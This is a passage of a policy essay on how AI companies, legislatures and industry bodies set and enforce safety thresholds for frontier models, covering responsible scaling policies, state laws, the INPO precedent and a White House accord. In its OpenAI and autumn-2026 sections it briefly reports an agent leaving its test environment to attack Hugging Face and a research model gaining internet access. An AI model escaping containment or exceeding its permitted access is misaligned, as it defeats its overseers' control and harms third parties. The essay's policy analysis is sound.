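Outside reviewers can freely criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish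 their comments within 30 days. Another outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic has since gone beyond the policy by giving some evaluators access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that these embedded evaluators have started work and that a White House accord encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Evaluators with that much access could make it far harder for a company to misjudge its own model unnoticed, but access does not give them a say in setting the thresholds.

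Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The table shows some of the main changes before and after the February 2026 rewrite.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; moved from testing every three months to every six | Fixed tests can miss new risks, and short deadlines led to hurried testing |
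| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programmes; stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that "ASL-3" security must stop | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risks in question |
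| April 2026 | Let the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | None stated in its log |
| July 2026 | Made clear that AI must actually accelerate overall progress to cross the automated-research threshold | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The July change shows how much can depend on a definition. Suppose AI tools make research three times as productive, while shortages of chips or money slow it by the same factor, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic would not regard the threshold as crossed, even if it believed that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It argues that the steady trend might well continue. Someone more worried about what happens when the shortages end could reasonably have drafted the threshold so that this case would cross it.

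The May 2025 change, which reduced the types of thieves Anthropic had to guard against under ASL-3, took effect only eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's explanation may be right, since its main concern at that level was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. But the company itself judged both whether the explanation was good enough and whether it had met the new standard.

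#### The end of the promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures fell behind. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still before the rewrite, allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the thresholds or if the company had put the required safeguards in place. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

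Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

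Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The company could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

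People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes future agreements harder. The policy's text supports Karnofsky, but Mowshowitz is right that people make plans based on what a company appears to promise, and few of them read the exceptions. The research centre GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to a promise nobody will keep, but fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

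Anthropic did not need the consent of anyone outside the company to change its policy. The new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't bring below its threshold. The two are consistent only if Anthropic counts some risks as tolerable because rivals would create them anyway.

Anthropic can still pause when it wants to, and said so explicitly in an April 2026 revision. In November Amodei announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which the company will judge for itself.

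### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. Outside experts may test models or comment on the evidence when OpenAI invites them to.

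OpenAI paused work on Astra after deciding on 7 August 2026 that the model might have reached this threshold. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company had set the threshold itself and that its internal rules required stronger safeguards before development could resume.

OpenAI was also dealing with a July breach, in which an agent built on two of its models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the breach and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for tighter control. The company paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold for longer. It also told its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not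 show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These measures were expensive, and they are good evidence that a threshold can restrain the company that wrote it. The Astra restrictions began before OpenAI was certain the model had crossed the threshold. However, the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had been about to release a similar model.

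On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal, its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, and the company presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of standards rather than only a response to the breach. There is a reasonable case for revising old thresholds, because the people who wrote them were guessing about models nobody had yet built. But a company that changes its thresholds just as its models reach them will face suspicion, and OpenAI alone decides whether the new ones are stricter.

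In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper described full safety cases as a goal, and OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

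Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, instead of listing the exact safeguards future models will need. This is more flexible, and probably better suited to a technology that changes every few months, but it gives more power to whoever judges the arguments. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company installed a safeguard it had listed in advance, but whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion, and at both companies the executives and, in some cases, the board decide.

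### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". It published the framework's first version in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. One level covers models that significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks, leading to "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". For example, an attack that once cost $1 million would cost $100,000 or less.

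Google also sets an early-warning threshold below each critical one to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks in early 2025. Google disclosed this, said a model might reach the critical level within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. Under the framework at the time, internal councils reviewed the company's response.

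Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure but call it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it, and what to do next. They want governments, universities and civil society groups to help set thresholds as well as check them. Analysts can estimate whether a model makes an attack ten times cheaper, but deciding to start extra safeguards at ten times rather than three is a value judgement.

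### What happens when a rival is less careful

All three companies' rules take account of what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google's provision is looser, since its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company may also lower the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that have caused no demonstrable severe risk.

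OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can weaken its safeguards, but the least careful company still determines that limit. If a rival sells a model with no filter on questions about biological weapons, even a weak filter at OpenAI would be more protective. OpenAI would still have to show that weakening its filter added little overall risk, which would be easier once attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

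Anthropic had a similar clause before February 2026. Its current promises depend on rivals in a different way and apply to highly capable models, those that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until it matches their standard.

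If Anthropic and three rivals had equally capable models, and two of the rivals were careful and one was reckless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Yet a binding promise would be most useful in a close race with one reckless participant. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises don't cover, and the board and the trust would have to approve any risk report that relied heavily on the rival's behaviour. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

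Microsoft, Meta and Amazon measure what a model adds to the tools already available. Every rival's release shifts that baseline, so rivals influence the three companies' thresholds even without a special clause. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the Forum objects that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others carry on. The Forum thinks companies need a common approach but has not yet settled on one.

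### What the laws require

Anthropic says that the company frameworks helped inform early AI laws, and the laws clearly resemble them. Laws in the European Union and several American states require developers to write a framework but mostly let them choose its thresholds.

| Law | Trigger | Harm it covers | Who chooses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale; no number of deaths | The developer, which must justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office |
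| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the duty to publish a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | The developer |

California's definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It sets a numerical minimum for how severe such an incident must be, but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. A large developer must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but it could comply whether it tolerated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 50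 deaths or a 1 in a million chance.

Fifty deaths is also far below the harm companies have in mind for some of their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a comparison, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. In its main policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, and it addresses California's definition in separate documents.

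California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under state law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company may change its framework, but must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Letting a court enforce what was a voluntary promise is a gain, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises Anthropic for being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. He says the framework has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. If he is right, Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than the document it wrote for regulators, which leaves out some of the most dangerous uses.

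New York came closest to setting a limit of its own. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A court might then have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, regardless of the developer's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the prohibition and largely follows California's approach.

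Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York acts as transparency legislation that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei argues that disclosure was the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but he now wants federal law to also let the government block dangerous releases.

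The European rules give developers less freedom. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must set risk acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify, including measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The developer must justify the criteria, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back or restrict a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

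A company selling in Europe sets its own threshold first, but the European Commission may later find it too lax. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have the model restricted or withdrawn where necessary, and fine a developer that does not comply.

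## The case for industry self-governance and the objections to it

Many people in the industry and in the Trump administration think companies should go on setting the thresholds. After meeting AI executives in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Supporters seldom set out the whole argument, but a strong version goes like this:

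1. Companies know more than anyone else about the systems they build.
2. They can change their rules faster than a legislature can change a law.
3. A disaster at one company would hurt them all, so each has a reason to police the others.
4. Therefore industry should set the thresholds.

The case for self-governance also assumes that whoever has the knowledge, speed and motive to set safety thresholds should have the authority to set them. Someone could accept that industry has all three and still want a parliament to decide how many deaths to risk. These advantages still matter to people who reject self-governance, because they might be lost if a government took over the job.

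### What companies know

Companies train the models, see the test results first and watch how customers use the product. Trump has said that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy, thinks self-regulation worked in nuclear power because the industry supplied the best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none.

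The premise is broadly true of factual questions, such as how much a model helps an attacker, but it doesn't settle the value question of how much extra danger the public should bear.

Companies also don't always act on what their staff know. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the July attack on Hugging Face, and that the company ignored these concerns while executives pressed for faster testing. A defender of self-governance could reply that staff at any large company raise many concerns, that the important ones are obvious only afterwards, and that a government office would have known even less. That is fair, but a regulator with a right to see internal warnings would at least not have been under pressure to launch a product.

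Companies can also share their knowledge by lending engineers to an outside body or letting evaluators work inside their offices, as Anthropic has begun to do. This reduces their advantage in expertise. For now, such access mostly depends on the company's consent, so the expertise argument is partly about who controls the information. It strongly supports letting companies help design the tests, but only weakly supports letting them decide how much risk is tolerable.

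### How fast the rules can change

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in 2026, whereas New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson says advances in the technology have "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report on AI. A company can also tighten its rules before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

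But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released a model under that standard, which left outsiders little time to object. A slower process would give them more time, which has some value when the company that sets a rule profits from changing it.

Not all parts of a threshold need to change at the same speed. A test of a model's biological knowledge may be out of date within months, but there is no obvious reason for the number of deaths society will risk to change whenever a company trains a new model. A legislature could set the tolerable risk and let an agency revise the tests.

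The best reply is that agencies are slow too. They have to hire specialists, consult, and defend their decisions in court, and a rule that arrives a year late may address the wrong danger. This is a serious problem if a government wants to write detailed tests or prescribe safeguards, but much less of one if it only wants to set the limit that those tests and safeguards must uphold.

### Whether companies share the same fate

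In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The accident happened at one plant, but the loss of support affected every operator in the country.

AI companies may face the same danger. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry and bring on a new "AI winter", a long collapse in support for the technology. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) He also points out that a shared reputation encourages free-riding. Suppose one of five equal companies can gain $2 billion by skipping a safety test, but skipping it does $5 billion of expected damage to the industry's reputation, spread equally among the five.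 The company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it skips the test, and the other four expect to lose $1 billion each.

In this example the premise is true as stated, because the four careful companies have a strong incentive to police the fifth. But they cannot do so without some power over it, and the careless company would bear too little of the damage itself to be deterred.

The problem remains even when developers have good intentions. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%, rising to about 65% with ten developers.

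A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep damaging information quiet. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both of them began to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement to avoid further public fallout, Trout reports, and the case ended abruptly. Fear for the industry's reputation also discourages only the harms that the public would notice and blame on AI. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to plan an epidemic, investigators might never find out.

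### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit they founded in 1979 to inspect their plants. They fund it through membership dues, and their executives make up its board. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO and the industry jointly write performance objectives, which often go beyond the legal requirements. Teams that include experts from other companies then visit each plant and judge how well it meets them. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind, in addition to about 360 permanent and seconded staff.

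After a visit, the inspectors brief the plant owner's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. It then checks that the company has fixed the problems the inspectors found. The reports are confidential, which probably makes staff more candid with the inspectors but prevents the public from judging either the plant or the inspection. INPO does encourage plants to show their results to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure someone reports it.

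Much of the pressure to comply comes from other executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives had to attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where those with poor results answered to their peers. Michael Morris, chairman of a company that ran both nuclear and coal plants, said he always knew what was going on at the nuclear units but was less sure about the coal ones.

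INPO can go further by taking a complaint to a company's board or suspending a member. By 2007 it had never suspended a member, but a suspended company would have had difficulty getting insurance. The industry's insurer, which the nuclear companies own together, sells policies only to INPO members and considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. During its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had resolved safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

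The NRC backed INPO's self-regulation with its power to revoke a plant's licence. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, in which INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer pressure had evidently not been enough, and INPO needed a regulator the company had reason to fear.

INPO's record looks impressive by its own figures. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 median output was above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because there is no American nuclear industry without INPO to compare it with. The industry's trade association,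 NEI, credits the companies, the NRC and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

Both INPO and the regulator were fallible. In 2002, after more than two decades of peer inspection, the industry learned that the head of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant had deteriorated, and INPO traced this partly to a poor safety culture. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), the American watchdog group POGO accuses the NRC of leaving significant safety problems unresolved for years. If POGO is right, putting a public regulator behind an industry body does not guarantee that anyone will act on safety problems.

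Other industries have looked to INPO as a model. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recommended a private safety institute for offshore drilling that would supplement government enforcement and be separate from any trade association. The American Petroleum Institute already wrote standards for the oil industry, but the commission thought its work as the industry's chief lobbyist compromised it, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

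### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, wants AI companies to build something similar. It would need only a handful of members to cover most of the frontier market. The nuclear industry created INPO in the same year as the accident, without an act of Congress. Anyone who thinks the danger from AI is close has reason to value that speed.

However, the NRC, not INPO, set the safety goals that defined how much risk from reactors the public should bear. INPO helped companies do better than the law required. It is therefore good evidence that rivals can inspect one another rigorously, but it does little to support letting industry set the thresholds.

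AI companies also don't face the pressures that made INPO work. The United States doesn't license frontier developers, so no agency can revoke a developer's licence. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government no longer seems able to make a credible threat to step in. The industry has political influence of its own. Cyprus Mail's *Trump, tech giants agree voluntary AI safety standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That doesn't prove the money had any effect, but companies that fund a president's allies may worry less about what his agencies will do.

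Competition makes inspection harder too. Nuclear companies could lend experts to inspect other plants without revealing much of commercial value. An AI engineer who spent a month inside a rival's laboratory might learn things worth billions. Victor expects few companies to part with key employees, and suggests hiring engineers who are worried about AI and paying them well. This might work, but these inspectors would have less recent experience building frontier systems than INPO's visiting experts have running reactors.

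The financial incentives also differ. A power plant that runs at 91% of its capacity produces about 44% more electricity than one that runs at 63%, so fewer breakdowns and shutdowns mean more revenue. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, because customers dislike models that delete their files. But a developer loses money for as long as it keeps a dangerous model off the market.

Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, citing E&E News, reports that only one of nine new nuclear companies has joined. Every earlier operator joined. An AI institute would have the same trouble recruiting start-ups and more trouble recruiting foreign developers, who might not care what American companies thought of them.

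INPO's history also casts doubt on the idea that companies act once they understand their shared fate. After Congress amended the law in 1975, nuclear operators had to help pay for a major accident at any company's plant, but Trout notes that they created no effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. AI companies have had several alarming incidents, but Victor doubts that any was serious enough to produce strong self-regulation. If he is right, AI companies may not regulate themselves effectively until after the kind of disaster that safety thresholds are supposed to prevent.

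### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

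- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

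The accord contains no thresholds. An auditor would check whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a developer that tolerated a 1 in 100 chance of disaster could pass as easily as one that tolerated 1 in a million. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which might eventually include common thresholds.

The accord has no legal force either, although Trump called it "morally binding". *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* (Rozen and Alper, 2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law later might make sense.

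Supporters see this flexibility as an advantage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, approves of letting companies choose a technically skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking public promises. That would make the accord easier to enforce, but when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, argues that a company that failed to fix problems its auditors had found would be penalised under securities law and other existing powers.

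The accord was also a change of position for this administration. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, recalls that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" and that officials distrusted the politics of the people best placed to carry them out. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that leading companies had already promised most of what is in the four commitments, but suggests that the regular meetings could matter more. Dario Amodei has warned that companies might break antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together, and a lawsuit already accuses four of them of doing so. Companies might treat the accord as permission to talk, though nobody knows whether a court would accept that interpretation.

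Critics object that the companies remain in charge. Safety advocates told Rozen and Alper that the laws Sacks relies on apply only after harm is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than the companies' chief executives. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. INPO's visiting inspectors, by contrast, had a reason to be tough, because an accident at the plant they were inspecting could damage their own employers.

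Even the Cato Institute sees gaps in the accord. A new company that never signed could ignore it, and smaller developers may one day have to follow standards they had no part in writing. The accord also does not specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or what the government may do if they are not. Cato worries that this gives the executive branch too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. Earlier that month, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had raised a related objection to plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint standards body. He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

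### The conflict of interest in numbers

A company's preferred threshold can differ from society's even if the company is honest and estimates every risk correctly. Suppose that releasing a model earns a company $5 billion and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is therefore $1 billion, which is less than it earns from the release, while the total expected harm is $10 billion.

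| Expected gain or loss | Company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from release | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Harm | −$1 billion | −$10 billion |
| Result | +$4 billion | −$5 billion |
| Benefit to users beyond what they pay | None | +$7 billion |
| Result with that benefit | +$4 billion | +$2 billion |

Without the benefit to users, release pays the company $4 billion and costs society $5 billion. When that benefit is included, release is worthwhile for both, and the company's selfish decision is also the right one. The example therefore shows that the interests of the company and society diverge, but not that companies always choose badly.

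The divergence matters most when someone sets a threshold. Releasing a model benefits the company as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 in 200. It benefits society, counting the users' $7 billion, only if the chance is below about 1 in 830. A company that set the threshold in its own interest would therefore accept roughly four times as much risk as society should. When the chance fell between those two limits, the company would release the model even though everyone else would lose more than it gained.

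A developer can also be too cautious. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer only $500 million but give users $20 billion in extra benefits, with the same chance of the same disaster. The developer would expect to lose $500 million by releasing the model, so it would hold it back, even though society could expect to gain $10.5 billion.

In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sacks argues that AI companies have selfish reasons to be careful, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He is right that liability helps. In the example, it makes the company count $1 billion of the expected harm, but not the other $9 billion, because no court can collect money that a bankrupt company doesn't have. Insurance would close only a little of the gap, since Trout estimates that commercial insurers could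 cover at most about $20 billion.

Nuclear operators would also not pay the full cost of their worst accidents. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American law caps their liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Congress accepted this limit, but it also required the operators to get a licence.

Another reply is that executives care about more than profit. They have families and reputations, and an epidemic could kill them too. This surely makes some of them more careful than the example implies. But competition discourages caution. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a company that holds back gives up much of its $5 billion and may prevent little of the harm. Amodei himself has said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough.

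### How the companies have behaved

Events in autumn 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, although no law required it to. According to the company's November account of how it manages frontier risk, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Stopping its most valuable work for eleven days suggests that the company cared about more than its next release, though it might have done so to avoid another embarrassing breach.

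Anthropic went further in one respect by acting without an incident to respond to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to give it time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

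Anthropic's six-week delay may achieve little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that other developers would keep working, and Anthropic would continue its own smaller-scale research. The estimate is uncertain, and the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its own model safer. But the estimate supports Amodei's view that one company cannot slow the frontier much alone.

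Many people doubt Anthropic's motives as well as its influence. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

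The signatures express a judgement but add no new evidence about what Anthropic did, and people with such different views of AI probably signed for different reasons. The charge is still serious, because Anthropic does both of the things it describes. Anthropic usually argues that having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving it to careless ones. That could be true, but every company in the race can say the same about itself. Anthropic announced its delay twelve days after the statement. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism played any part.

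OpenAI's treatment of its own staff raises a different problem. On 9 October it announced the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

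Both accounts could be partly true. A company must protect some information, especially about weaknesses attackers could exploit, and the researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their work required. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, those communications did harm regardless of who was right about the rule. The case for letting companies set thresholds relies heavily on what their staff know, and employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an executive or an outside evaluator that a model is dangerous.

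## Government licensing and the power to block a release

People who want governments to set safety thresholds often say that frontier AI should need a licence. They use "licence" to mean at least five different legal powers, some of which still let the company set the threshold.

Registration only tells the government who is building frontier systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would fine large developers $10,000 for each day they developed or ran a frontier model without filing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill gives officials no grounds to reject a complete filing, so companies would still set their own safety thresholds.

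A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms. The developer decides before release which steps are reasonable. A court may later disagree, and its decision on the threshold is final, but courts usually rule only after something has gone wrong.

Mandatory testing requires a developer to let outsiders examine a model, and whoever designs the tests chooses what to measure. But if a bad result has no legal consequence, the company still decides how much risk to accept.

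Under licensing in the strict sense, a developer cannot release a model until a public authority agrees that it is safe enough. The authority sets the threshold, either in published rules or case by case.

Unlike licensing, an emergency power lets a developer release a model unless an official finds it dangerous enough to stop. The official therefore sets a threshold for the worst cases, and the company's own threshold applies to the rest.

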